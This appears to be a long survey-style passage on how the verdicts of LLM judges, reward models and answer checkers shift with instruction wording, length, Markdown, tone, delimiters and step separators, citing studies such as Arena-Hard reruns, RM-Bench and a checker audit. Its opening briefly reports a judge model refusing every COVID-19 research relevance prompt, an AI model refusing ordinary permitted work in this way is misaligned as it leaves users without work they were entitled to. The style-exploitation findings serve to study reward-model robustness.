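Instructions about how to reply can affect whether a judge gives a usable verdict. In the relevance task of JudgeSense, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave unreadable replies to 33% of the prompts on one side of the comparison and 12% on the other. Two of the five relevance instructions don't require a one-word answer, which may partly explain the unreadable replies. The same judge refused about a quarter of the relevance prompts, all of them about COVID-19 research, while Claude Haiku 4.5 refused none.

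In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) made larger changes to the instruction. The study used Arena-Hard, a benchmark in which a judge compares a model's answers with those of a baseline model. Yorke kept the 500 prompts fixed, along with the answers from the candidate, GPT-4.1 mini, and the baseline, o3-mini. The judge was GPT-4.1 at temperature zero.

The judge model judged each pair of answers twice, once in each order. Each time it chose one of five labels, ranging from one answer being significantly better, through a tie, to the other being significantly better. Yorke converted the labels to numbers from −2 to 2 and averaged the two verdicts. A positive average counted as a win for GPT-4.1 mini, a negative one as a win for o3-mini, and zero as a tie.

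Yorke varied three parts of the instruction:

- **Criteria:** Arena-Hard's usual list, which includes helpfulness, relevance and concision, or a version that puts accuracy first.
- **Reply:** reasoning followed by a label, or the label alone.
- **Description:** nothing, or a sentence saying that the prompt comes from a coding task.

Together these make eight instruction packages. Yorke ran the default package three times and the others twice, all on the same day.

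### What an unchanged rerun altered

Over its three runs, the default package gave GPT-4.1 mini similar overall scores of 52.8, 54.0 and 53.5 out of 100. But on average, 21.2% of the prompts switched between win, tie and loss from one run to another.

The overall score stayed steady because the changes mostly cancelled out. Between the first two runs, 105 prompts changed outcome, with 56 moving towards GPT-4.1 mini and 49 towards o3-mini. Most moved into or out of a tie, and only about 2% of all prompts switched from one winner to the other. Outcomes changed most often in close contests. When one run produced a tie, another run gave a different outcome 43.4% of the time, compared with about 5% when the judge had strongly preferred one answer.

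Even the small movement in the overall score was enough to change a model's rank on a leaderboard. Yorke scored the three default runs with Arena-Hard's own method and ranked GPT-4.1 mini among 27 other models. It came 11th, 7th and 11th. Its rank varied this much because several neighbouring models were within about two points of each other.

The 21.2% is probably high for a judge at temperature zero. Yorke deliberately chose two models with nearly equal scores, which produces many close comparisons, and each outcome depends on two verdicts. Two models further apart in ability should give steadier results.

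### What the different packages altered

To measure a package's effect, Yorke took the percentage of outcomes that differed between the package and the default, then subtracted the average rerun disagreement of the two. For example, the label-only package and the default differed on 41.6% of outcomes. Reruns changed 21.2% of outcomes for the default and 5.6% for the label-only package, an average of 13.4%, so the excess is 28.2 percentage points. JudgeSense uses the same calculation with the sign reversed, so this excess would be a loss of 0.282 there.

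| Package | Change in overall score | Outcomes that differ from the default | Rerun disagreement | Excess (points) | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | – | – | 21.2% | – | 18.5% |
| Coding description | +0.47 | 23.3% | 17.7% | 3.8 | 18.2% |
| Accuracy first | −0.49 | 26.9% | 19.3% | 6.7 | 21.1% |
| Accuracy first, coding description | −0.35 | 28.2% | 19.3% | 7.9 | 19.3% |
| Label only | −4.09 | 41.6% | 5.6% | 28.2 | 43.5% |
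| Label only, coding description | −3.52 | 37.7% | 7.0% | 23.6 | 41.0% |
| Accuracy first, label only | −3.96 | 46.6% | 2.0% | 35.0 | 52.7% |
| Accuracy first, label only, coding description | −3.71 | 44.3% | 3.4% | 32.0 | 50.6% |

The label-only packages had by far the largest effect, and most of it came from ties. When Yorke switched from the default to the label-only package, 31.4% of the prompts became ties, 6.2% stopped being ties, and only 4.0% changed from one winner to the other. Each tie pulls the overall score towards 50, and the scores for all four label-only packages were between 49.4 and 49.9.

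These ties can occur because the judge found the answers equally good both times, or because it preferred whichever answer came first and so picked a different model each time. Both cases average to zero, so the tie rate alone doesn't show which happened.

The label-only packages were also much more repeatable, which is plausible because a judge that writes several paragraphs has many chances to vary before it reaches a verdict. The 28.2-point figure is harder to interpret because it includes this difference in repeatability. A developer who now uses the default package may be more interested in the 20.5-point figure, which is how many more outcomes would change with a switch to label-only than with another run of the default.

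By the same measure, replacing GPT-4.1 with Gemini 2.5 Flash changed outcomes 19.0 points more often than a rerun did, while the overall score moved by only 0.18. Yorke ran that comparison months earlier and with looser controls, but it suggests that changing the instructions can matter about as much as changing the judge.

The accuracy-first criteria had a smaller effect. The share of outcomes that changed was 6.7 points higher than with reruns, but the overall score fell by only half a point. Some of these changes are expected, because a judge told to put accuracy ahead of helpfulness should sometimes choose a different winner, so this isn't a test of harmless rewording.

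The coding description added 3.8 points overall. It added 5.5 points on the mathematics prompts, where it was false, and 2.2 points on the coding prompts, where it was true. The 2.2-point estimate is not clearly different from zero, so a correct description of the task may have had no effect.

Only 131 of the 496 prompts with complete results kept the same outcome across all 17 runs. Yorke can't say which verdicts were right for most of the prompts whose outcomes changed, but one programming prompt included three worked examples that could be used to check the answers. GPT-4.1 mini's program failed all three and o3-mini's passed all three. In an earlier set of runs, the judge declared GPT-4.1 mini the clear winner under the default package but chose the working program under the accuracy-first package. When Yorke reran the default package three months later, the judge chose the working program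 under that package too. This is a single case, but it shows why a changed verdict on one prompt is poor evidence that new instructions are better.

### Which part of a package matters

Each package changes several instructions at once, so Yorke's results can't isolate the effect of a single wording. The default tells the judge to write its own answer before reading the others critically, and to correct any mistakes. The label-only package removes both steps and the explanation. The accuracy-first package also removes the step of writing an answer.

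Under the accuracy-first criteria, however, the label-only version differs less from the version with reasoning than it does under Arena-Hard's usual criteria. It removes little besides the analysis and one sentence about the role of helpfulness and safety. Ties still rose from 21.1% to 52.7%, a larger increase than under the usual criteria. The loss of the reasoning therefore explains the ties better than the loss of the judge's own answer.

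In *AgentJudgeBench*, Verma, Saha and colleagues (2026) found that reasoning made almost no difference in another setting, where judges graded an AI agent's plans for which software tools to use and in what order. Each judge scored four aspects of a plan, such as the choice of tools, as 0, 0.5 or 1. A program scored the same aspects by fixed rules, and Verma and colleagues measured how closely the two sets of scores agreed. Switching off extended reasoning in one judge, QwQ-32B, changed this agreement by at most 0.3 percentage points in 24 comparisons.

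The two results are compatible. QwQ-32B still had to justify each score in one sentence, and it followed detailed rules on a narrow task. Verma and colleagues also measured average agreement, which can stay the same while individual scores change. Yorke's judge had to compare two complete answers of similar quality, so it had more to consider and fewer clear reasons to prefer either one.

### JSON and free-form prompts

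Verma and colleagues also compared two kinds of judge prompt. One asked for scores in JSON, a structured text format, and gave rules for each aspect. The other was free-form, with a one-sentence instruction. The judge could see the correct plan with both prompts. The table shows how much closer the structured prompt brought the judge's scores to the program's.

| Judge | Model that wrote the plans | Easy tasks | Medium tasks | Hard tasks |
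|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | Llama-3.3-70B | +4.8 to +6.5 points across the three levels | | |
| QwQ-32B | SmolLM3-3B | +3.9 points | +2.4 points | −0.8 points |

With the first pair of models, the structured prompt had the largest effect of any setting Verma and colleagues tested. With the second pair, its advantage shrank, and on hard tasks the free-form prompt was slightly better. Both the judge and the model that wrote the plans had changed, so it is unclear which change was responsible.

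Comparing the two prompts doesn't isolate the effect of the JSON format, because the structured prompt also adds scoring rules. It explains how to score each aspect and tells the judge to ignore parameter values and treat the program's scores as the truth. A judge given the program's rules should agree with the program more often, whatever format it replies in. Testing the format alone would require giving the same rules in both prompts and changing only the layout of the reply.

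A narrower experiment in the same study changed the judge's default score. When the judge couldn't see the correct plan, the standard prompt told it to give 1.0 unless it found a clear fault. On hard tasks, lowering this default to 0.5 raised agreement with the program by 1 point or less for plans from the three strongest models, but by 4.1 points for Llama-3.1-8B and 5.6 points for SmolLM3-3B. The weaker models made more mistakes, and a judge that starts from full marks gives too much credit when it misses them. The default therefore matters most when the judge compares models of unequal ability, because a high default inflates the weaker models' scores more and narrows their gap with the stronger ones.

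## Length, Markdown and tone of the answer

Two answers to the same question usually differ in style as well as substance. One may be longer, sound more confident or more polite, or use more Markdown, the notation in which asterisks, hyphens and hash signs produce bold text, lists and headings. Reward models and judges respond to all of these differences, and it isn't always obvious whether they should.

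### How a reward model comes to score style

Training on a pair of answers raises the reward model's score for whatever the preferred answer has more of. If people choose the longer answer more often than not, training can unintentionally make the score rise with length.

Preference data lean mildly toward longer answers and lists. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) cites an earlier count in which the longer answer was preferred in 56% to 63% of pairs, depending on the dataset. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examines 2,500 pairs from the data behind the Skywork reward models. When only one of the two answers contained a list, people had chosen that answer 65.5% of the time.

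Suppose a reward model could detect only whether an answer contains a list. To match this imbalance in the data, it would have to give the answer with the list a 65.5% chance of winning. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, that takes a score bonus of ln(0.655/0.345), or about 0.64. A real model also uses the content, so it needs a smaller bonus if lists tend to come with better content. But a list is much easier to detect than a subtle mistake, so training may still teach the model to rely on the list.

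With a fixed bonus of 0.64, an answer with a list would always beat the same content without one, even though people chose lists only 65.5% of the time. So a lopsided result on such pairs is only weak evidence that a model overstates people's preference for lists. The bonus does more harm when the content differs, because the answer with the list wins unless the other scores more than 0.64 higher on substance.

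### How little formatted data it takes

In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) measured these preferences. For each format, they took 200 answers that used it, made a version of each without it, and tested which version a model preferred. A model with no preference would choose the formatted version about 50% of the time.

In Zhang and colleagues' training data, fewer than 2% of the answers contained bold text, and lists were about 20 times as common. A reward model trained on this data preferred the bold version in 89% of the tests and the list version in 92.5%. The researchers then deleted every training pair that contained the format and added back a few pairs in which the formatted version of an answer counted as better than the unformatted one.

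| Added pairs, as a share of the training data | Bold version preferred | List version preferred |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |
| 1.40% | – | 79.5% |

Added pairs making up less than 1% of the data were enough to create a strong format preference. These pairs were unusually effective because their two answers differed only in format. In ordinary data, a formatted answer also differs in content, so the same number of ordinary pairs would probably have less effect.

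Zhang and colleagues interpret the 57.5% in the first row as a bias that remained after the deletion. I would not rely on that interpretation, because the standard error with 200 pairs is about 3.5 points, and another model they trained without formatted pairs came out at 49%.

Format preferences also vary between models. GPT-4 Turbo, used as a judge, preferred the version with emojis in 87% of the tests, while the reward model FsfairX-Llama-3-8B preferred it in 15%. ArmoRM-Llama3-8B favored bold text 98% of the time and showed no preference for or against lists.

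### RM-Bench and its three styles

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tests whether style can make a wrong answer outrank a correct one, which pairs with identical content can't show. Its 1,327 prompts cover chat, code, mathematics and safety.

Each prompt starts with one good and one bad answer. For code and mathematics, the language model GPT-4o answered each prompt repeatedly until it had produced both a correct and an incorrect solution. For chat, the bad answer contains deliberate factual errors, which human annotators checked. For safety, the bad answer either helps with a harmful request or refuses a harmless one.

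These original answers are detailed and use Markdown. GPT-4o removed the Markdown from each one without changing the content, then summarised the plain text to make a short version. In the chat domain, the good answers average 423 tokens with Markdown, 351 in plain text and 40 in the short version.

Pairing three versions of the good answer with three of the bad one gives nine comparisons per prompt. Each comparison's difficulty depends on which answer has the richer style.

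| Good answer | Against a short bad answer | Against a detailed plain bad answer | Against a detailed Markdown bad answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | Normal | Hard | Hard |
| Detailed, plain | Easy | Normal | Hard |
| Detailed, Markdown | Easy | Easy | Normal |

In one example, the reward model URM-LLaMa-3-8B gave a score of 4.48 to a correct answer explaining that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition. A wrong answer that replaced "superposition" with "entanglement" scored 4.47. Adding seven words about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the end of the wrong answer raised its score to 4.66. This increase of 0.19 was much larger than the 0.01 difference between the correct answer and the original wrong one.

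### What the gap between easy and hard measures

Suppose the richer style adds a fixed bonus b to an answer's score, and the good answer leads by a margin m on content alone. The good answer's total margin is m + b in an easy comparison and m − b in the matching hard one, so it wins the easy one if m is above −b and the hard one only if m is above b. Easy accuracy minus hard accuracy is therefore the share of pairs whose content margin lies between −b and b, the pairs where style decides the verdict. This is an approximation, because real bonuses vary from answer to answer.

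Two papers from 2026 give scores for all three levels. The last row comes from Wang and colleagues, who trained that model themselves. The other rows come from *SteerRM* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026), which measured the models before applying its method for reducing style effects.

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Easy minus hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu-3-8B | 91.9% | 73.8% | 33.9% | 58.0 |
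| GRM-Gemma2-2B | 87.6% | 68.2% | 39.1% | 48.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | 90.7% | 75.8% | 43.8% | 46.9 |
| Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B | 88.9% | 74.9% | 47.3% | 41.6 |
| QRM-Llama3.1-8B-v2 | 87.8% | 73.4% | 47.5% | 40.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Base-RM-RB2 | 85.5% | 73.3% | 51.0% | 34.5 |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | 83.9% | 73.7% | 53.7% | 30.2 |
| Gemma 2 9B trained on Skywork data | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% | 45.2 |

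Tulu and URM are equally accurate when both answers have the same style, but when the bad answer has the richer style, URM is right 54% of the time and Tulu 34%.

The gap can also be negative. In the original 2024 results, the chat model SOLAR-10.7B, used as a reward model, scored 57.5% on easy comparisons and 69.4% on hard ones, so it tended to favour the plainer answer. A correction that only reduces the style bonus should lower easy scores and raise hard ones, and *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) found that existing corrections did this.

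*BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) reports higher hard scores for five other reward models, from 44.6% to 60.0% with a mean of 52.5%. Its averages weight every prompt equally, and a third of the prompts are about safety, where these models averaged 84.7%. RM-Bench's own method weights the four domains equally, which lowers the mean to 46.0%, almost the same as the 46.2% for the six Llama-based models that Sun and colleagues tested. On chat, code and mathematics alone, their mean is 33%, so these models chose the bad answer about two times in three when it had the richer style.

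Newer training data seems to help. The one recent Skywork model among the five has only 1.7 billion parameters but scored 54.9% by RM-Bench's method, against 46.6% for the 8-billion-parameter Skywork model that led the benchmark in 2024. Wang and colleagues report that this newer series, whose developers curated 26 million preference pairs, is the most robust to length and formatting on RM-Bench.

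Style explains only part of the gap. Two of the three hard comparisons pair a short good answer with a detailed bad one, and summarising an answer also removes information. Only the comparison between detailed plain text and detailed Markdown isolates the effect of layout.

### The format gap

Sun and colleagues define a measure for layout alone. For a prompt x, the format gap is the score of the Markdown version of an answer minus the score of the plain version:

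Δ(x) = f(x, Markdown version) − f(x, plain version)

A reward model unaffected by layout would have a gap of zero for every prompt. To make the pairs, Sun and colleagues had GPT-4.1 mini write 500 answers in Markdown and then remove only the Markdown symbols. A program checked that no symbols remained, and the researchers read 50 pairs to confirm that the information was the same. Small differences can still remain. In their printed example, about planning a surprise party, the plain version omits the heading's words, "Planning Tips", as well as its hash signs.

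The win rates in *From Lists to Emojis* show how often the same kind of gap is positive for each format. ArmoRM's gap for bold text was positive in about 98% of pairs, and FsfairX's gap for emojis was positive in about 15%. But a gap of 0.01 counts the same as a gap of 3 in a win rate, even though the smaller gap would matter only for near-ties, such as the first two answers about Schrödinger's cat, and the larger one could override a serious mistake. An auditor therefore needs to compare the size of the gap, in score units, with the same reward model's typical margin between good and bad answers.

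### Confidence, politeness and apology

Tone can change scores in the same way. Sun and colleagues added polite phrases such as "glad to help" to the wrong answers in 200 math and code pairs. The accuracy of a Skywork reward model fell from 65.5% to 61.0%, which is a net drop of 9 correctly ranked pairs.

Hedging had a larger effect. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on answers that began with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". When the correct answer was the hedged one, accuracy dropped by an average of 22.6%. A hedge is only partly a matter of style, because it also tells the reader how far to trust the answer. But the models also scored confident wrong answers above hedged wrong ones, even though the hedge should have helped there.

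Safety judges usually label one answer at a time, so the effect of style can't cancel out as it might between two answers written in the same style. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite 100 answers, half of them unsafe, as bullet points, as news reports and as stories. Human annotators gave at least 99% of the rewritten answers the same label as before. Bullet points barely affected the four judges, and news style had mixed effects. With the story versions, three judges missed more unsafe answers. The largest increase was from 12% to 36% of the 50 unsafe answers. The same three judges also flagged fewer safe answers as unsafe, so the narrative tone seems to have made them more lenient overall.

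Apologies matter because models often apologise when they refuse an unsafe request. In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) added an apology to the start of answers and had 11 judges compare each one with its original. The two versions are equally safe, so the right verdict is a tie. Nine judges favoured the apologetic version, by between 39 and 97 percentage points. One showed almost no preference, and one favoured the version without the apology.

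The effect was much smaller in a realistic comparison. When the apology appeared in all the answers from one of two competing models, that model's win rate moved by at most 15 points. This difference is expected, because a nearly identical pair starts with a margin close to zero, so even a small change in score can reverse the ranking. A 15-point shift can still change which model looks safer.

Most of these judges date from 2024 or earlier. Bharadwaj and colleagues tested one of them, GPT-4o, and two later models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on answers that flattered the user. The judges chose the flattering version about 75% to 85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time. All three models are now more than a year old, so the figures may not hold for current judges.

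### Is style part of quality?

Readers may like lists and headings. If so, a reward model that scores them highly is predicting people's preferences correctly, and training it to ignore lists and headings would make it less accurate. The strength of this argument depends on what else differs between the answers being compared.

Reward models' preference for structured answers largely matches people's. Bharadwaj and colleagues took 100 questions from Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between two models' answers, and had GPT-4o produce a version of each answer with the same content but more structure. The reward models they tested preferred the structured version 89.5% of the time, about as often as the majority of the three people who judged each pair. The models disagreed with the human majority on only about 15% of the pairs, the lowest figure for any of the five features in the study.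 Training the models to resist structure slightly increased their disagreement with people.

The low disagreement is weak evidence that the models can identify when a list is useful. If a model and a group of people each picked the structured version 89.5% of the time, but independently of each other, they would disagree on 19% of the pairs. Most of the agreement therefore reflects a shared preference for structure. That preference justifies only a bonus large enough to decide between answers of similar quality.

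Longer answers often contain more information, and someone who asks a broad question may reasonably prefer a 351-token answer to a 40-token one. A fair test of length adds words without adding content. When Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant did this with safety answers, the judges' win rates changed by no more than about 2 points, which suggests that some of the apparent preference for length in other studies was a preference for detail.

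Fein and colleagues ran a similar test on school mathematics problems, with correct answers that averaged 171 words and padded versions that averaged 477. An older reward model chose the correct answer over a wrong one more often when the correct answer was padded. Several newer models chose the correct answer less often when it was padded, and sometimes preferred a concise wrong answer. Their developers had selected training data to remove the preference for length, and seem to have overcorrected. The objection doesn't apply to either result, because the padding didn't change whether the answer was correct.

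It also doesn't cover every way of sounding thorough. When one answer in a pair used more jargon or made vaguer claims, the reward models in Bharadwaj and colleagues' study disagreed with the human majority more than half the time.

**Better style on a worse answer.** In RM-Bench's hard comparisons, the worse answer contains an error or is unsafe. To cover cases that depend on taste, Liu, Miao and colleagues built Arena-StyleConflict, a set of 1,000 answer pairs from Chatbot Arena votes. They kept English conversations with a single question, no code and a clear winner. In each pair, the user voted for the shorter answer, and the other answer was at least 1.3 times as long and had at least as much Markdown.

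| Reward model | RM-Bench hard, domains weighted equally | Arena-StyleConflict |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3-1.7B | 54.9% | 22.9% |
| InternLM2-7B | 46.9% | 50.7% |
| GRM-Llama3.1-8B | 46.0% | 34.1% |
| GRM-Llama3.2-3B | 44.4% | 36.2% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 37.8% | 20.3% |

On average, the models agreed with the user on only 32.8% of the pairs. The test leaves out every vote for the longer answer, so this figure can't be used to estimate how often the models are wrong in general. People often like structure and detail, and a model that reasonably favors them would score lower here than on a test that included those votes. Each vote also comes from one user, and another user might have voted differently. Still, a model that ignored length and formatting and predicted users' preferences better than chance should score above 50%. Four of the five scored far below that because they kept choosing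 the longer answer when the user had voted against it.

The model with the best hard score on RM-Bench came second to last on Arena-StyleConflict. Much of its lead on RM-Bench comes from code, which Arena-StyleConflict doesn't include. It scored 55.3% on code, where no other model reached 33%, but only 31.5% on RM-Bench's hard chat comparisons. With only five models, the difference in rankings could be a coincidence, but a developer who needs a reward model for chat should check its chat results before trusting an average across domains.

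## Delimiters, whitespace and answer markers

A separator, such as a line break, a heading mark or the box around a final result, usually has no bearing on whether an answer is right, but it can still change a verdict in four ways. It can change the tokens a model receives, mark where one part of a prompt ends and the next begins, or determine which part of an answer a program extracts. In a process reward model, it can also determine where the software reads a score and how many scores there are.

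### One character between worked examples

*A single character can make or break your LLM evals* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested separators on models answering multiple-choice questions, not on verifiers. It put worked examples before the questions and changed only the character between the examples. It tried 30 characters, including a newline, a comma and a hash sign. The table shows accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and the gap between the best and worst characters on MMLU and on ARC-Challenge.

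| Model | Best on MMLU | Worst on MMLU | Mean on MMLU | Gap on MMLU | Gap on ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52.0% (newline) | 33.7% (&) | 39.8% | 18.3 | 5.8 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 60.2% (!) | 30.8% (?) | 43.4% | 29.4 | 10.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 65.0% (!) | 41.5% (#) | 49.7% | 23.5 | 1.8 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 80.2% (!) | 64.2% (closing bracket) | 73.7% | 16.1 | 2.6 |
| GPT-4o | 78.6% (@) | 33.0% (?) | 69.3% | 45.6 | – |

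Su and colleagues report that the choice of delimiter character could put any model first on MMLU. This can only be true of the three smallest models, because Llama-3.1-70B's worst score is higher than the best score of either Llama-3.1-8B or Gemma.

The gaps compare the two most extreme results out of 30, so they overstate the effect of a typical change of delimiter. GPT-4o's score with a question mark accounts for more than half the variance in its results. But the standard deviations on MMLU, between 3.7 and 8.8 points, are still large enough to reorder models of similar ability. The effect also depends heavily on the benchmark. It was small on ARC-Challenge for most models, but on commonsense-QA the gap was 29 points for the smaller Llama and 40 for the larger one.

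Some of this may come from rigid scoring, the problem that Hua and colleagues identified in earlier studies of prompts.

Su and colleagues explain the effect through attention, the mechanism by which a language model weighs earlier tokens when it computes the next one. In their view, a good separator helps the model find the relevant entry in the prompt. In their task, the prompt lists keys with their values, and the model has to return the value for one key. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy ranged from 0% to 95%, depending on the separator. With a newline between entries instead of a space, the attention score for the correct key was 25% higher relative to the other keys.

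The explanation is plausible but incomplete. The researchers estimated attention with feature ablation, which removes parts of the input and records how the output changes. A model that answers correctly for any reason will depend more on the correct key, so the higher attention score may partly reflect the higher accuracy. The explanation also doesn't account for why a newline works better than a space. Newlines probably separate entries more often in the training data, but the researchers didn't test that.

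Naming the separator in the prompt raised average accuracy on all three benchmarks. Qwen2.5-7B gained 14.2 points on MMLU, and the smaller Llama gained 27.9 points on commonsense-QA. Fine-tuning a small Llama model on text with varied separators didn't reduce its sensitivity.

Some judge instructions include graded examples, so the character separating them could also affect the judge's verdicts, though Su and colleagues didn't test this. The closest evidence from reward models is the punctuation test by Wu and colleagues, where extra spaces lowered accuracy by at most 2.3 points. A separator that tends to accompany correct answers can do far more damage.

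### Boxes and headings around the final answer

In the RewardBench mathematics items, the final result was in a box in every correct answer and under the heading "# Answer" in every wrong one. A reward model could rank all of these pairs correctly by looking only at the marker, without doing any mathematics. Wu and colleagues swapped the two markers to see whether models were using this shortcut. In the triangle problem, they put the correct result, 76°, under the heading and the wrong result, 90, in a box.

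| Model | Accuracy with original markers | Accuracy with swapped markers |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 95% | 73% |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 91% | 71% |
| Skywork-Critic-Llama-3.1-8B | 95% | 80% |
| Skywork-Critic-Llama-3.1-70B | 97% | 83% |
| GRM-Llama3.2-3B | 93% | 80% |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | 98% | 91% |
| GRM-Llama3-8B | 91% | 86% |
| Self-taught-evaluator-70B | 84% | 79% |
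| QRM-Llama3.1-8B | 55% | 53% |
| InternLM2-20B | 94% | 95% |

A model that relied only on the markers would have gone from 100% to 0%. Nine of the ten models stayed above 70%, so they relied mostly on something else. Accuracy still fell by about 10 points on average, and only InternLM2 was unaffected.

If a box adds a fixed bonus to an answer's score, the drop in accuracy is the share of pairs in which the marker determines which answer wins. For the smaller Skywork reward model, this share is more than a fifth, and accuracy with the same marker on both answers would be between 73% and 95%. The earlier changes in raw scores are consistent with a fixed bonus. By the same reasoning, the gap between easy and hard comparisons in RM-Bench is the share of pairs in which style determines which answer wins.

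Even 73% may overstate the model's ability, because a reward model could also be using formatting differences that remain after the markers are swapped. In the triangle problem, for example, the correct answer sets out its working as aligned equations, while the wrong one is ordinary prose.

Wu and colleagues conclude that the models had overfitted to particular answer formats. The experiment shows that the original benchmark rewarded this preference, but not where the models learned it. After the swap, which left the mathematics unchanged, InternLM2 rose from fifth to first among the ten, and the smaller Skywork reward model fell from about third to eighth.

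### Where a process reward model reads its scores

A process reward model depends on separators more directly, because they determine what counts as a step. In the training method that Lambert describes, each step is labeled correct, neutral or incorrect, and the training loss uses only the token at the end of the step. If a solution uses different separators from the training data, the software may read a score at a kind of token that the model was never trained to score.

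*PDCR* (2026) lists three ways developers set step boundaries: training the model to write labels such as "Step 1:", cutting where its confidence changes, and applying simple rules to the text. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) splits the text into steps at newlines and classifies each step by how much an ordinary reward model's score changes between the newline before it and the newline after it. The first step has no newline before it, so the method uses the score at that step's first token.

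Such rules fail when a model doesn't write the expected separator. *PRPO* (2026) argues that the label "Step" works poorly for models not trained to use it, and instead splits the text at tokens where the model's predictions were especially uncertain. *ExpRL* (2026) relies on headings with three hash signs because its starting model already wrote at least one in 98.3% of its answers. But the number of headings per answer collapsed during training with a length limit. A related model trained without the limit kept a much wider range of heading counts, which suggests that the limit caused most of the collapse. A separator that is reliable at the start of training may therefore become rare later.

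The effect of a misplaced cut depends on how the software combines the step scores. *VersaPRM* (2025) considers taking the lowest score, the last score or the average. The scores below are invented to show the difference, and they assume that an extra line break doesn't affect the scores of later steps.

| Line breaks | Step scores | Average | Lowest | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.9, 0.9, 0.4, 0.8 | 0.75 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
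| First step split into three full sentences | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.4, 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| First step split in mid-sentence | 0.2, 0.9, 0.9, 0.4, 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

Splitting a step gives it more weight in the average, so the average would change even if the model's scores were perfect. An extra cut can lower the lowest score but can't raise it, and it doesn't change the last score unless the cut comes near the end. The last row represents a problem described in *A Survey of Process Reward Models*, where a model penalises a valid step because the cut came at an awkward point. The survey doesn't measure how often this happens.

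No published study appears to have measured what happens when only the step separator changes. Shihab, Afrin and colleagues (2026) provide the closest evidence in *EST-PRM*, where they changed the number and order of the steps. They generated five solutions to each of 1,000 mathematics problems and put errors into half of them. They then inserted redundant steps that restated or checked earlier ones, or reordered steps that didn't depend on each other, without changing the final answers.

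For models that average their step scores, they give a formula for the effect of redundant steps. If a solution has k steps with an average score of r, and m extra steps have an average score of q, the overall score changes by

m / (k + m) × (q − r)

Suppose a correct solution and a wrong one each have eight steps, with average step scores of 0.80 and 0.74. Adding four restatements that each score 0.95 to the wrong solution raises its average by 4/12 × 0.21 = 0.07, to 0.81, which is higher than the correct solution's. The formula assumes that the original steps keep their scores, although a process reward model computes each score from all the text before it.

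The next table shows how well scores correlated with correctness across the 4,687 solutions in the final analysis, and how much each change reduced the correlation. The last column gives the share of solutions whose score rose by more than 10% after the researchers inserted redundant steps.

| Model | Original correlation | Drop with redundant steps | Drop with reordered steps | Solutions scored over 10% higher |
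|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd-7B | 0.381 | 0.128 | 0.152 | 22.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 0.434 | 0.089 | 0.035 | 47.6% |
| Skywork-o1-Open-PRM | 0.412 | 0.048 | 0.115 | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek-Math-PRM | 0.395 | 0.093 | 0.049 | 38.8% |
| RLHFlow-PRM-8B | 0.100 | −0.059 | −0.014 | 1.9% |

Redundant steps raised nearly half of the Qwen model's scores by more than 10%, but they still tracked correctness better than Math-Shepherd's. RLHFlow looks robust mainly because its scores had little connection with correctness to begin with.

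The results for reordering are less reliable. Three annotators checked a sample of 500 altered solutions and found that the reasoning was no longer coherent in 11.3% of the reordered ones, compared with 3.6% of those with redundant steps. The researchers removed the invalid solutions they found, but some probably remained among the solutions that weren't checked, and a good model should score invalid solutions lower.

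These figures don't isolate the effect of separators, because redundant steps add text as well as boundaries. When Shihab and colleagues inserted neutral filler instead, Math-Shepherd's correlation fell by only 0.012, so the content of the added steps seems to matter more than their length. A direct test would change only the line breaks.

### An audit of rule-based answer checkers

A direct test does exist for answer checkers. In September 2026, Xin published an audit of four rule-based checkers. Xin starts with an answer known to be correct and rewrites it in a way that can't change its mathematical value. For example, adding a full stop after ½ written in LaTeX, the notation for typesetting mathematics, leaves its value unchanged. If a checker accepts the first version as a match for the reference but rejects the second, the rejection is certainly a mistake, which Xin calls a certified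 false negative. The test doesn't need a person to label the answer or a second model to decide whether the checker is right.

The method can also find false positives. If an edit changes the value, for instance by adding one to it, any acceptance is certain to be a false positive. This test revealed the error with large numbers described earlier.

Xin started with 4,990 correct answers, 2,000 of them synthetic and the rest from existing mathematics datasets. Xin applied 43 kinds of edit to these answers, which produced 307,420 verdicts. Each check ran separately with a five-second limit.

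Two further rules keep the audit from blaming a checker unfairly. The first uses a contract matrix, a table of the kinds of answer each checker is meant to handle. Some checkers rely on another program to take the result out of its box, so they aren't at fault for rejecting a boxed answer. Xin reports such cases separately. The second rule distinguishes a rejection from a failure to return a verdict, such as a crash. Coverage is the share of inputs on which the checker returned a verdict. Without this distinction, a checker that crashed on every wrong answer would seem to have rejected them all.

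The table shows how often each checker accepted the equivalent rewrites. The last column follows from Xin's separate results for rewrites outside each checker's contract.

| Checker | Rewrites within its contract | Accepted | Coverage | Accepted on all 31,266 rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| String normaliser from DeepSeek-Math | 28,570 | 95.2% | 100% | about 87% |
| Three-stage cascade | 31,266 | 87.3% | 87.3% | 87.3% |
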